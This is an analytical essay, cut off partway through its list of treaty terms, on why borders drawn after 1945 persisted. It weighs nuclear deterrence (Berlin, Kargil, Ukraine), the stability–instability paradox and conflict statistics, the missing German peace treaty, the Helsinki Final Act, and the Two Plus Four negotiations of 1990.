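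On 24 June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western half of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, but they did not deter the blockade. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy through. Truman chose to supply the city by air instead. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This type of aircraft had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not yet carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

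Both governments chose moves with a low risk of escalation and left the first shot to the other side. The Americans would have had to fight their way past Soviet troops to break the blockade on the ground, and the Soviets would have had to shoot down unarmed planes to stop the airlift. The bomb may have encouraged this caution, but so would the prospect of any major war three years after the last one.

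The second crisis began in November 1958, when both sides had nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, which he proposed to turn into a demilitarised "free city". If they did not agree, he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany. He let the deadline pass, set another in June 1961 and dropped that one in October, two months after East Germany had closed the border. Late that month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for about 16 hours before both withdrew.

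Extended deterrence, which covers an ally, was hard to make credible here because the calculation applied to Washington too. If West Berlin was worth 1 to the United States and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, Washington should have refused any response with more than about a 1 per cent chance of causing one. A deliberate nuclear strike to save half a city abroad made no sense on those terms. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* (1966), reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling tentatively put the dividing line at the national border. He thought that threats to defend the homeland are credible without being spoken, while governments have to work to make threats to defend anywhere else believable.

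Schelling argued that a threat could deter by leaving something to chance. The approximately 11,000 American, British and French soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but attacking the city would have meant killing or capturing them, and nobody could be sure of controlling what followed. The United States could deter Khrushchev by convincing him of that risk, even if he doubted that it would choose nuclear war.

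### When nuclear risk weakens the defender

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) shows that this kind of risk can also work against the defender. In Schram's model, deterrence requires that the defender would fight and that the attacker would expect to lose by fighting. Wars between evenly matched armies last longest, and a longer war gives more time for an accident or misjudgement to cause a nuclear exchange.

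In a simplified version of the model, let v be what the land is worth to each side, and k the ongoing losses from the war, including the nuclear risk. Here k is 10 without nuclear weapons and 12 with them. The defender will fight if its chance of winning a conventional war is at least 1 − v/k, and the attacker will hold back if the defender's chance is at least v/k. The defender needs an army strong enough to meet both conditions.

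| Value of the land to each side | Nuclear risk | Defender willing to fight from | Attacker holds back from | Chance of winning the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (6) | No | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| High (6) | Yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Low (3) | No | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Low (3) | Yes | 75% | 25% | 75% |

If both sides value the land highly, the nuclear risk lets the defender manage with a smaller army. If neither values it much, the defender needs a larger one, because the attacker will otherwise expect it to back down. Schram puts West Berlin in the high-value group and much of Latin America, Africa and Asia in the low-value one. This could help explain why the United States did not use battlefield nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since a higher risk of escalation would have made it less willing to keep fighting there.

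The model predicts fewer wars when nuclear risk is higher, either because the attacker is deterred or because the defender lets the attacker have the land. The line stays where it was only in the first case, so a long peace between nuclear powers is not enough to show that nuclear weapons hold borders in place.

Nobody can directly measure how much Moscow and Washington valued West Berlin, so the model is easier to fit to a past crisis than to use to predict one. The model does explain why Kennedy did not rely on nuclear threats alone. In July 1961 he asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra defence spending, much of it for conventional forces.

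### Kargil and the stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons could make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less to fear from fighting a limited one. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

Their standard example is the Kargil war of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. During the winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line in Kashmir and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops usually left empty at that time of year. The posts overlooked a road that supplied Indian forces further north. India discovered the intruders in May and sent in infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw in July, under American pressure. The fighting killed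 more than a thousand people.

The operation was an attempt at a fait accompli, a quick seizure that forces the other side to either accept it or start a war. The posts had no garrison or inhabitants, so Pakistan could take them at little immediate risk. India did not accept the loss, but it did not widen the war as it had in 1965, when its army attacked towards the Pakistani city of Lahore.

Scholars disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly argues that foreign opinion could not have restrained the government with an election approaching and the public angry, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) compares the two accounts and concludes that the available evidence cannot settle the question. Kapur's account does at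 least rest on direct testimony, whereas Ganguly reasons by elimination.

The theory also has two versions, which make opposite assumptions about the risk of escalation. In Snyder's version, limited war becomes more likely because escalation is unlikely. In Robert Powell's 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith summarise, Pakistan benefits from a high risk of escalation because the danger stops India from using its larger army. If both versions count, almost any clash between nuclear powers fits the paradox.

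Nuclear powers do not always hold back once fighting starts. Schram argues that they sometimes use more force to finish before something goes wrong. In November 1956 about 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest and defeated the Hungarian revolution within eight days. But Moscow feared that the revolt would spread, so it had reason to hurry even without any nuclear risk.

After India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, President Trump said that the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". Indian and Pakistani analysts cited in Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park takes the conflicts of 2025 as evidence that nuclear weapons now encourage limited force more than they protect the status quo. But even if nuclear weapons made the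 clashes of 1999 and 2025 more likely, they did not help either side move the line in Kashmir, which stayed in place both times.

### What the statistics can show

An early estimate by Robert Rauchhaus (2009) implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other than two states without nuclear weapons. Statistical models can produce numbers this extreme when an event almost never happens in one of the groups. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered better suited to the data and found no significant difference in the risk of war. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because states pursue wider interests once they have the bomb.

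In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh challenges this last finding with a further analysis. In it, nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to start military disputes, and they were less often involved in them. In the full article, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Suh objects that Bell and Miller included every possible pair of states and pooled them as if they were comparable.

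The objection matters because few pairs of states are relevant. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954–2010 contain about 566,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. Both states had nuclear weapons in only 1,115 of these, and many of those were friendly pairs such as Britain and France. Most of the observations without two nuclear states are of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which had little to fight about.

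Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately, using a method called synthetic control. For each, they combined other rivalries into a blend that matched its level of conflict before both states had nuclear weapons, then compared the rivalry with the blend afterwards. The blend for India and Pakistan was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel and 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, with Nicaragua and Costa Rica making up most of the rest.

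| Rivalry | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the blend |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower, but with only four years of data |

Only one of the three supports the paradox, and that result may have another explanation. An insurgency broke out in Indian Kashmir in 1989, just before the date used for Pakistan's bomb, and it would probably have raised tension anyway. However, Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports the paradox, finding more conventional conflict between nuclear powers when neither has much to gain from striking first, as Snyder would have expected.

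These studies may also have missed much of the fighting. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. In *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast, Atwell and Logan discuss how nuclear risk pushes rivals towards arming proxies and covert action. The correlation is hard to interpret because nuclear-armed states include the great powers, which had the money and the rivalries to fight through proxies anyway. But indirect conflict can move a line. North Vietnam used Soviet and Chinese weapons to erase the one at the 17th parallel, without any nuclear power attacking another.

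Most of this work measures violence, not whether territory changed hands. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons can make a government more willing to give up land, because a state that can rely on nuclear retaliation has less need of extra territory for its defence. According to the theory, however, the state will compromise only if its nuclear force is mature and its domestic politics allow concessions. Otherwise, it will tighten its hold on the disputed land. The evidence comes from case studies of Israel and South Africa.

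Israel's record shows how much a nuclear state's behaviour can vary. In December 1981 it extended its law to the Golan Heights, captured from Syria, and four months later it completed its withdrawal from Sinai, captured from Egypt. Nuclear weapons may not be needed to explain the difference, since Egypt had offered peace and Syria had not. If the theory is right, though, deterrence can sometimes make lines easier to change by agreement instead of preserving them.

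### Would the lines have held without the bomb?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace. The superpowers remembered the Second World War, were fairly content with what they had gained from it, and knew that another conventional war would be ruinous. Soviet doctrine favoured supporting revolutions over invading Western Europe. Mueller thought nuclear war would have been worse, but that leaders already had enough reason to avoid a large war.

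The calculation at the start of this section shows how this could be true. If a conventional world war did 20 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold would rise from about 1 per cent to about 5. An attack on West Berlin in 1961 would surely have carried more than a 5 per cent chance of a major war, so it would not have been worth the risk even without nuclear weapons.

The weakness in Mueller's argument is that leaders can persuade themselves that a conventional war will be short. Germany's leaders did so in 1914, and the memory of the war that followed did not deter Hitler in 1939. It is much harder to imagine an easy victory over a country with nuclear missiles. Nuclear weapons probably made little difference to cautious leaders in ordinary years, but more to anyone tempted to gamble in a crisis. No archive can confirm this, because it is a judgement about wars that did not happen.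 The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, written by a historian, points out that much of the theory about nuclear weapons rests on deduction.

Another rival explanation is the territorial integrity norm, which Mark Zacher defined in 2001 as the rule that states should not use force to change borders. He thought it emerged between 1919 and 1945, gained general acceptance by 1975, and has since been built into institutions. The norm could explain why borders also held between states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

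Hensel and Frederick measured the norm by counting treaty commitments. Some treaties forbid only violent changes to borders, which is Zacher's rule, while others require members to respect one another's territory in general. Each additional general commitment per state worldwide was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that a territorial claim would end by force in a given year, and of nearly 30 per cent in the odds that it would end by peaceful agreement. The narrower commitments had no clear effect on whether claims ended by force. A norm that made both outcomes less likely would keep provisional lines in place while the disputes over them stayed unresolved. But general commitments became common only from the 1960s, so they cannot explain why European borders held in the 1950s.

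*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes the influence of the norm against conquest. Its new data show that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that states still take territory but try to do so without war.

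This pattern fits the calculation well, because choosing an empty, undefended place reduces the risk more than the gain. But many of the states involved had no nuclear weapons, so challengers often feared an ordinary war. Altman's findings also suggest why the best-known lines of the 1940s were unusually safe. Soldiers guarded the borders through Germany and Korea, and millions of people lived behind them, so there was little that anyone could seize quietly.

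### Ukraine and the side that moves the line

Russia used nuclear threats while moving a border in Ukraine, whereas earlier nuclear threats had protected whoever wanted a line to stay. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and all five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, gave it assurances about its security and borders. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, eight years after annexing Crimea, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. NATO governments sent weapons but refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone.

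The American government's 2022 review of nuclear policy described Russia's arsenal as a "shield" for its aggression, as Suh notes. *Territorial aspect of nuclear deterrence since the war in Ukraine* (2026) calls this "geonuclear expansion", meaning that Russia used its nuclear power to help take territory. A comparison with Kuwait supports this reading. When Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove its army out within seven months. But Russia's conventional forces were also much stronger than Iraq's, and Ukraine was not an American ally, so the West might have stayed out even if Russia had had no nuclear weapons.

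According to the Nautilus Institute, some commentators believe that Western governments gave in to a bluff and could have helped Ukraine to win. Others think caution was right because a mistake could have led to nuclear war. Governments cannot settle this by experiment, and if they will not accept even a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, a threat that is probably a bluff is still enough to deter them.

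Russia's nuclear weapons did much less to protect the land it had taken. On 30 September 2022 Putin proclaimed the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them by all available means. Six weeks later the Ukrainian army retook Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and in August 2024 it crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Russia did not use nuclear weapons either time. Suh suggests that nuclear threats are more believable when a state is defending its own territory than when it is seizing someone else's. If so, declaring Kherson Russian did not make the threat believable to the Ukrainians, who valued the city far more than NATO did and were already at war.

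Russia did not invade Poland or Romania to cut off Western supplies to Ukraine. Both are NATO members under American nuclear protection, while Ukraine had only security assurances. So nuclear deterrence probably helped keep the war inside Ukraine, which protected NATO's borders but left Ukraine to defend its own without foreign troops.

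## The peace conference that was never held

Nuclear weapons made it dangerous to move a line by force, but governments could still have moved one by agreement. The victors at Potsdam expected to settle Europe's borders in a series of peace treaties, and they had completed five by 1947. They never concluded one with Germany, and the four occupying powers gave up their last rights there only under a treaty of 1990. Some of the lines drawn in 1945 may have lasted because the victors never held the conference that was supposed to review them.

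### Five treaties, and none for Germany

The Potsdam protocol, as published by the Office of the Historian, set up a Council of Foreign Ministers from Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. The council's immediate task was to draft treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland. It was also to prepare a settlement for Germany to accept "when a government adequate for the purpose is established". But the protocol ruled out a central German government for the time being. By the end of 1949 Germany had two governments, and neither bloc accepted the other's as adequate.

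The Council nearly failed at its first session, in London in September 1945. Under the protocol, only countries that had signed an enemy's surrender terms could draft its treaty, although France counted as a signatory for Italy. Molotov at first let France and China join every discussion, then insisted on the protocol's rule, and the ministers went home without agreeing on anything.

The foreign ministers made more progress in Paris the next summer. In early July 1946 they took only a few days to settle the future of Trieste, Italy's reparations to the Soviet Union and the date of a wider conference. Twenty-one countries then debated the draft peace treaties in Paris, but they could only recommend changes, and the Council made the final decisions. The parties signed all five treaties on 10 February 1947.

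Italy gave up its colonies, ceded most of the Istrian peninsula to Yugoslavia and owed $360 million in reparations. Finland ceded its Arctic port of Petsamo to the Soviet Union. Romania recovered northern Transylvania from Hungary but not Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union had annexed. Except around Trieste, these borders have hardly moved since, though some now belong to successor states.

All five countries had governments that could sign. The Western powers also largely accepted Soviet control of Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and the Soviet Union accepted Western control of Italy. But four armies shared control of Germany, and the ministers disagreed about what the country should pay and who should run its economy. They discussed Germany for more than six weeks in Moscow in the spring of 1947 and broke off another session in London that December. In 1951 their deputies met more than 70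 times in Paris but failed to agree on an agenda for another session.

### A settlement by accretion

Instead of holding one peace conference, Europe built its peace over many years from separate, partial agreements, including the Austrian treaty of 1955. Most of the others left open the question of principle that a peace treaty would have had to settle.

| Agreement | What it settled | What it left open |
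|---|---|---|
| Trieste memorandum, 1954 | Italy and Yugoslavia would each run one zone | Who owned the land |
| West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, 1970 | West Germany would respect the existing borders | Whether a united Germany would have to |
| Four-power agreement on Berlin, 1971 | Civilian access to West Berlin and its ties to West Germany | The legal status of the city |
| Treaty between the two German states, 1972 | Official relations between them | Whether they were still one nation |
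| West Germany's treaty with Czechoslovakia, 1973 | The Munich Agreement of 1938 was void | Whether it had ever been valid |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | No European state would attack another's borders | Whether those borders were final |

The Italian peace treaty made Trieste and its surroundings a free territory under a governor whom the UN Security Council was to appoint, but the Council never agreed on one. British and American troops kept running the zone that contained the city, and Yugoslav troops ran the zone to the south. The list of parties in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on German External Debts* (1959) shows that the two zones joined that agreement separately, in June 1953 and March 1954. In October 1954 Italy took over the city's zone and Yugoslavia kept the other, with a small adjustment to the line between them. That line had begun as a temporary division between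 military zones, and a 1975 treaty made it a border.

Willy Brandt's government negotiated West Germany's eastern treaties. In the Moscow treaty, West Germany called Europe's existing borders inviolable, including the Oder–Neisse line and the border with East Germany. It maintained that it could bind only itself, not a future united Germany. It also gave the Soviet government a letter stating that the treaty did not conflict with the aim of German unity.

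President Nixon described the Berlin negotiations in similar terms in a report to Congress quoted by the Nixon Foundation. Reuniting the city would have been ideal but "was not feasible", he said, and cutting West Berlin off from West Germany was unacceptable. In the agreement of 3 September 1971 the Soviet Union promised unimpeded civilian traffic. The Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany, although the ties between them could grow. The four governments could not agree on what to call the place, so parts of the text refer only to "the relevant area".

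### "Inviolable" and unchangeable frontiers

Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania and Andorra, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted it to endorse the borders of 1945. According to *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act* (Sadigbayli, 2022), Western governments wanted to avoid a substitute peace treaty that accepted the division of Germany and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. They agreed to take part on the understanding that the document would not be legally binding.

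The compromise depended on two passages in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). In Principle III, the signatories regard one another's frontiers as "inviolable" and promise not to attack them or demand the seizure of territory. Principle I, on sovereign equality, still allows states to change their frontiers in accordance with international law, "by peaceful means and by agreement".

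| What a government does | If frontiers are inviolable | If frontiers are unchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a neighbour to take land | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Demands that a neighbour hand over land | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Proposes a change and accepts a refusal | Allowed | Pointless |
| Agrees with a neighbour to move the border | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Agrees with a neighbour to merge | Allowed | Forbidden |

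West Germany cared most about the last row. It had wanted the text to treat inviolability as merely part of the ban on force but had to give that up. It did get the ban on force placed ahead of inviolability, as in the Moscow treaty. The Western delegations also secured the verb "assaulting", which suggests violence, while the Russian text has a word closer to "encroaching".

The sentence on peaceful change took longer to negotiate. The communist governments accepted that neighbours could adjust a border voluntarily, but they feared that putting this beside the promise of inviolability would encourage German claims. The negotiators therefore moved the sentence to Principle I. In February 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted a version "without the word 'only'", according to the U.S. State Department. Without that word, the sentence reads more like permission to change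 frontiers by peaceful agreement than a limit on changing them.

An American briefing paper in the Ford Library records the Western position that the Helsinki Final Act neither formally recognised Europe's frontiers nor made them unchangeable. Soviet leaders nevertheless presented it at home as confirmation of the results of the war. Both readings had some basis. West Germany could still legally seek reunification, but only with the consent of the states concerned. The Soviet Union had no intention of consenting in 1975.

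### Was the real settlement made in 1963?

In *A Constructed Peace*, Trachtenberg (1999) argues that Europe's real settlement had taken shape by 1963, seven years before the first of the eastern treaties. In his account, the great powers' main quarrel over Germany was about nuclear weapons more than land.

President Eisenhower wanted the Western Europeans to defend themselves eventually, so that American troops could go home. But Western Europe could not have stood up to the Soviet Union alone unless West Germany had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders found that intolerable, and Trachtenberg thinks moving towards it might have led to war. Soviet pressure on Berlin from 1958 was largely a response to the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

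To end the crisis, Kennedy offered to respect the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany non-nuclear if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone. Soviet leaders understood the offer from the middle of 1961 but held out, according to *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010). They thought the Americans were making concessions out of fear, and that prolonging the crisis might bring more concessions. They gave up that approach after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the two countries came close to nuclear war. In August 1963 West Germany reluctantly signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. Because West Germany could not defend itself without nuclear weapons, American troops had to stay.

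This explains why Berlin was quiet for the rest of the Cold War, although nobody signed anything about it until 1971, and how Europe managed without a peace conference. The two states most able to upset the existing lines had already agreed to accept them. On this view, in the agreements of the 1970s both sides mostly wrote down what they had already accepted.

The 1963 date is less convincing, because the deal was tacit and historians have to infer it from how governments behaved. After Cuba, both sides had reason to be careful even without a deal. West Germany's nuclear status remained in dispute, and in 1964 NATO governments were still discussing a jointly owned nuclear fleet partly crewed by Germans. *Trading Power*, a history of West Germany from 1963 to 1975, argues that the country's renunciation of military power was neither inevitable nor steady. A volume from the German Historical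 Institute ties the nuclear renunciation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified only in 1975. The evidence fits a bargain that began in 1963 and took about a decade to become secure.

### Did the lack of a forum protect the lines?

The lack of a peace conference may have made the postwar lines harder to challenge, even if, as Trachtenberg's account implies, there was little left for one to settle. A government that disliked a line had no conference agenda to put it on and had to raise its claim alone. At a conference where every government has demands, one more attracts little attention, but a West German minister who asked for Silesia in 1960 would have alarmed Poland, the Soviet Union and his own allies.

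A conference also lets governments trade one claim for another. Suppose one change would benefit government A by 5 and harm government B by 3, and another would do the reverse. Each government would reject the change that harms it if that change were proposed alone, but if they approve both in a single vote, each gains 2. Without a conference, one of them has to give way first and trust the other to return the concession later. If A goes first, it loses 3 at once and gains 5 only if B keeps its word. A should therefore agree only if it thinks the chance of that is above 60 per cent, and rival blocs seldom trusted each other that much.

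The Council's bargains of July 1946 fit this argument, but its later history does not. The foreign ministers discussed Germany again in 1949, 1954, 1955 and 1959. In May 1959 the Western governments presented an overall peace plan that included ceilings on American and Soviet forces, according to Time's *The Real German Question*. Both German states had advisers at the talks. The ministers had a forum and a package of possible trades, but they still failed because neither bloc would risk a united Germany allied with the other.

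Governments also found ways to exchange concessions without a peace conference. West Germany would not ratify the Moscow treaty until the four powers reached an agreement on Berlin, and NATO refused to attend a European security conference before then. The Soviet Union would not bring the Berlin agreement into force until West Germany ratified the Moscow treaty. The treaty and the agreement both took effect on 3 June 1972, so neither side had to go first.

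The Soviet Union had the most to gain from keeping the borders of 1945, yet it was the main sponsor of an all-European conference, an idea that had been around since 1954. West Germany, which had the largest claims against those borders, was wary of it. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that the lack of a forum protected the borders. If it had, the Soviet Union should have opposed a conference and West Germany should have wanted one. Both expected a conference to confirm the borders, since the Soviet army defended most of them, and at Helsinki it largely did.

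The lack of a peace conference protected the losers' legal claims but did little to keep the postwar borders in place. Nobody could make West Germany sign away the borders of 1937 on behalf of the whole country, so it could go on claiming that the question was open. Governments could foresee what would happen at a German peace conference, and that was the main reason it was never held. The same was true of the UN review conference.

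### Who gained from waiting

West Germany also had a financial reason not to hurry a peace settlement. In the London Debt Agreement of February 1953, it promised to repay German debts from before the war and American, British and French aid from after it, and its creditors wrote off about half of the total. Article 5(2) of the agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, postponed Second World War claims against the German state by countries that Germany had fought or occupied, and by their citizens, "until the final settlement of the problem of reparation". German courts later turned away former forced labourers, ruling that their claims were premature.

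Delay greatly reduced the cost of the claims against West Germany. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an interest-free claim of 100 payable in 1990 had a present value of only about 16 in 1953. A peace treaty would probably have reopened the claims, so West Germany had a reason to avoid one, or at least to avoid calling any agreement a final settlement.

West Germany's reason to avoid a peace treaty does not show that it acted on it. Until 1990 the division of Germany would have prevented a treaty whatever West Germany wanted, so the incentive could make a real difference only once that changed. West Germany also paid some victims without a treaty. In 1952 it agreed to provide Israel with goods and money worth 3 billion marks, and between 1959 and 1964 it promised about 1 billion marks to Western European countries for victims of Nazi persecution.

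The Western powers also benefited from delay. Their rights to keep troops in West Berlin dated from the victory of 1945 and would last until a German settlement. In 1958 Khrushchev threatened to end those rights by signing a separate peace treaty with East Germany. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow, Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr similarly warned that accepting inviolable frontiers without qualification at Helsinki would conflict with the four powers' continuing rights over Germany as a whole.

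Japan and Russia still have no peace treaty. In 1951 Japan gave up the Kuril Islands in its treaty with the Western allies, but the treaty did not specify who would get them, and the Soviet Union refused to sign it. Japan maintains that the four southernmost islands were never part of the Kurils. In a joint declaration of 1956, the two countries ended the state of war, and the Soviet Union agreed to hand over the two smaller islands once they had signed a peace treaty. They have negotiated on and off ever since, so they have had opportunities to settle the dispute. Russia already holds all four islands and would have to give up land to get a treaty, while Japan would probably have to drop its claim to the two larger ones. Russia broke off the talks in March 2022, after Japan imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine.

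## What happened when the postwar order was reopened in 1989–1991

Governments finally negotiated Germany's status and borders in 1990, after the Soviet Union had stopped using force to hold its bloc together. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine, communist states had claimed a right and a duty to intervene wherever a communist government was under threat, as they had done in Czechoslovakia. On 24 December 1989, while Romanians were overthrowing their communist government, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told the American ambassador in Moscow that Washington could have the doctrine as "a Christmas gift". Matlock, who was the ambassador, recounts the conversation in *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (2024).

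The years 1989–1991 are the nearest thing to an experiment on why the postwar arrangements lasted, because the rivalry between the blocs ended while the vetoes, institutions, beneficiaries, familiar boundaries and nuclear weapons remained. Arrangements that collapsed had probably depended on the rivalry, while those that survived had some other support or no determined opponents.

The experiment is imperfect because Soviet leaders gave up their bloc before they lost their military strength. Soviet armies and missiles were about as strong in 1989 as in 1985, and roughly 380,000 Soviet troops were still in East Germany in 1990. Bipolarity in Waltz's sense ended only when the Soviet Union did, in December 1991.

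### Predictions and outcomes

If rival blocs had kept Europe's borders fixed, governments should have revived old claims once the blocs were gone, and NATO should have decayed along with the Warsaw Pact. If the postwar arrangements had lasted because they were hard to replace, governments should instead have extended the existing institutions. If the borders of 1945 had survived because there was no peace conference, they should have been in danger as soon as negotiators met.

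| Explanation | Prediction once the blocs have gone | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Arrangements that depended on the blocs collapse, and old claims revive | Germany united and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but NATO survived and Germany claimed no land | Partial |
| Amendment vetoes | Texts and rights change only if every veto player agrees | The UN Charter stayed as it was, and all four powers signed away their rights in Germany | Good |
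| Reinterpretation | Governments apply old texts to new facts | Russia took over the Soviet seat at the UN | Good |
| Switching costs | Governments extend old institutions instead of founding new ones | NATO, the European Community and West Germany's constitution all expanded eastwards | Good |
| Beneficiaries | People keep what the arrangements gave them | Poles kept the former German land, but East Germany's rulers lost their state | Partial |
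| Familiar lines | New borders follow old internal ones, with little fighting | The borders did, but war followed in Yugoslavia and the Caucasus | Good on place, poor on peace |
| Nuclear deterrence | Nobody attacks a nuclear power or its allies to move a border | Nobody did, but the Soviet Union broke up with tens of thousands of warheads | Barely tested |
| No peace conference | Old claims revive once talks begin | The talks confirmed the Oder–Neisse line | Poor |

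### From the open Wall to a united Germany

On 9 November 1989 an East German official announced new travel rules too early, and crowds got the guards to open the Berlin Wall. *Two plus Four* (Luy, 2011), a talk by one of the West German negotiators, reports that more than 340,000 people, over 2 per cent of the population, had left East Germany for the West by the end of the year. On 28 November Chancellor Helmut Kohl proposed a gradual path to a confederation, without consulting the occupying powers or his own foreign minister. Five days later he told President George Bush that a federation might take five years and that unity within two was impossible, according to the American notes cited in *German Unification* by Zelikow and Rice, who both worked on Bush's National Security Council staff. East and West Germany united ten months after that conversation.

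The four powers first turned to the institutions they had set up in 1945. Their ambassadors met in the Allied Control Council's old building in Berlin, which they had not used for 18 years. Zoellick (2000), the chief American negotiator, complains in *Two Plus Four* that the photograph of four victors and no Germans signaled to East Germans that the powers meant to stop them. President Mitterrand of France sounded out Gorbachev about slowing unification, but Gorbachev did not want to quarrel with Washington and Bonn over it.

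*On the road to unification* recounts that in February 1990 the East German government asked Bonn for money, and Bonn offered currency union instead. A few days later Gorbachev told Kohl that the Germans could decide for themselves when and how to unite. On 13 February the foreign ministers announced the "Two Plus Four" negotiation between the two German states and the four powers.

East Germans gave Kohl's allies a surprise victory in their first free election, on 18 March 1990. The West German mark replaced the East German one on 1 July, and the two states signed a treaty setting the internal terms of unification on 31 August. The six governments signed the external settlement in Moscow on 12 September, and Germany united on 3 October. Not every power had ratified the settlement by then, so the four Allied powers suspended their rights until it took effect. It did so on 15 March 1991, when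 the Soviet Union deposited the last ratification.

Bonn had refused to let the Two Plus Four talks become a general peace conference. Luy reckons that more than a hundred states could have claimed a seat at such a conference and that it would have lasted years, if not decades. If it had required unanimity, and each of a hundred states had independently been 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance of all agreeing would have been about 37 per cent. With six states it would have been 94 per cent. A conference would probably also have raised the reparation claims that the London Debt Agreement had postponed. West German diplomats even cared that the two German states came first in the name "Two Plus Four", because they wanted the four powers to negotiate with Germany rather than discuss it as a subject.

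### Why Bonn chose accession

West Germany's constitution of 1949 offered two routes to unity. According to Kommers in *The Basic Law*, its drafters called it the Basic Law and reserved the word "constitution" for a text that the whole nation would one day adopt. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution freely chosen by the German people took effect. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the Federal Republic, as the Saarland had done in 1957. Kohl's coalition chose Article 23 on 5–6 March 1990, according to Chronik der Mauer's *18 March*.

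Accession under Article 23 was quicker, which mattered because East Germany was losing people and money every week. Accession also extended West Germany's treaty commitments to the east almost automatically, including membership of NATO and the European Community. The Soviet Union opposed Article 23 for that reason, and dropped its objection only after the March election. Zoellick writes that American officials expected "a takeover, not a negotiated merger", because they thought most East Germans regarded the Federal Republic as the legitimate German state.

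*Constitutional Issues*, from an online history of the East German revolution, puts support for accession in February 1990 at nearly 90 per cent in the West and about 84 per cent in the East. Civil rights groups wanted a new constitution and submitted a draft to the East German parliament in April. The other parties rejected it because they feared it would slow unification.

The unification treaty, printed in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 1 1990* (1990), kept Article 146 in a revised form and recommended that parliament consider constitutional changes within two years. Parliament made modest amendments in 1994 and held no referendum. The constitutional lawyer Mangold argues in *German Reunification* that this indefinitely postponed the nation's right to make its own constitution, and that many East Germans experienced unification as something closer to annexation.

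The Basic Law is the clearest case of a provisional arrangement outliving its purpose, because it was meant to last until Germany reunified and stayed in force afterward. But it is a poor example of lock-in, because large majorities in both East and West Germany preferred it in 1990 and those who wanted to replace it had too few votes.

### What the Two Plus Four Treaty settled

The *Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany* (1990) has only ten articles. Its main terms were these:

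- Germany would consist of West Germany, East Germany and Berlin, and would never claim any other land.
- It would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and would cut its forces to 370,000 within three to four years.
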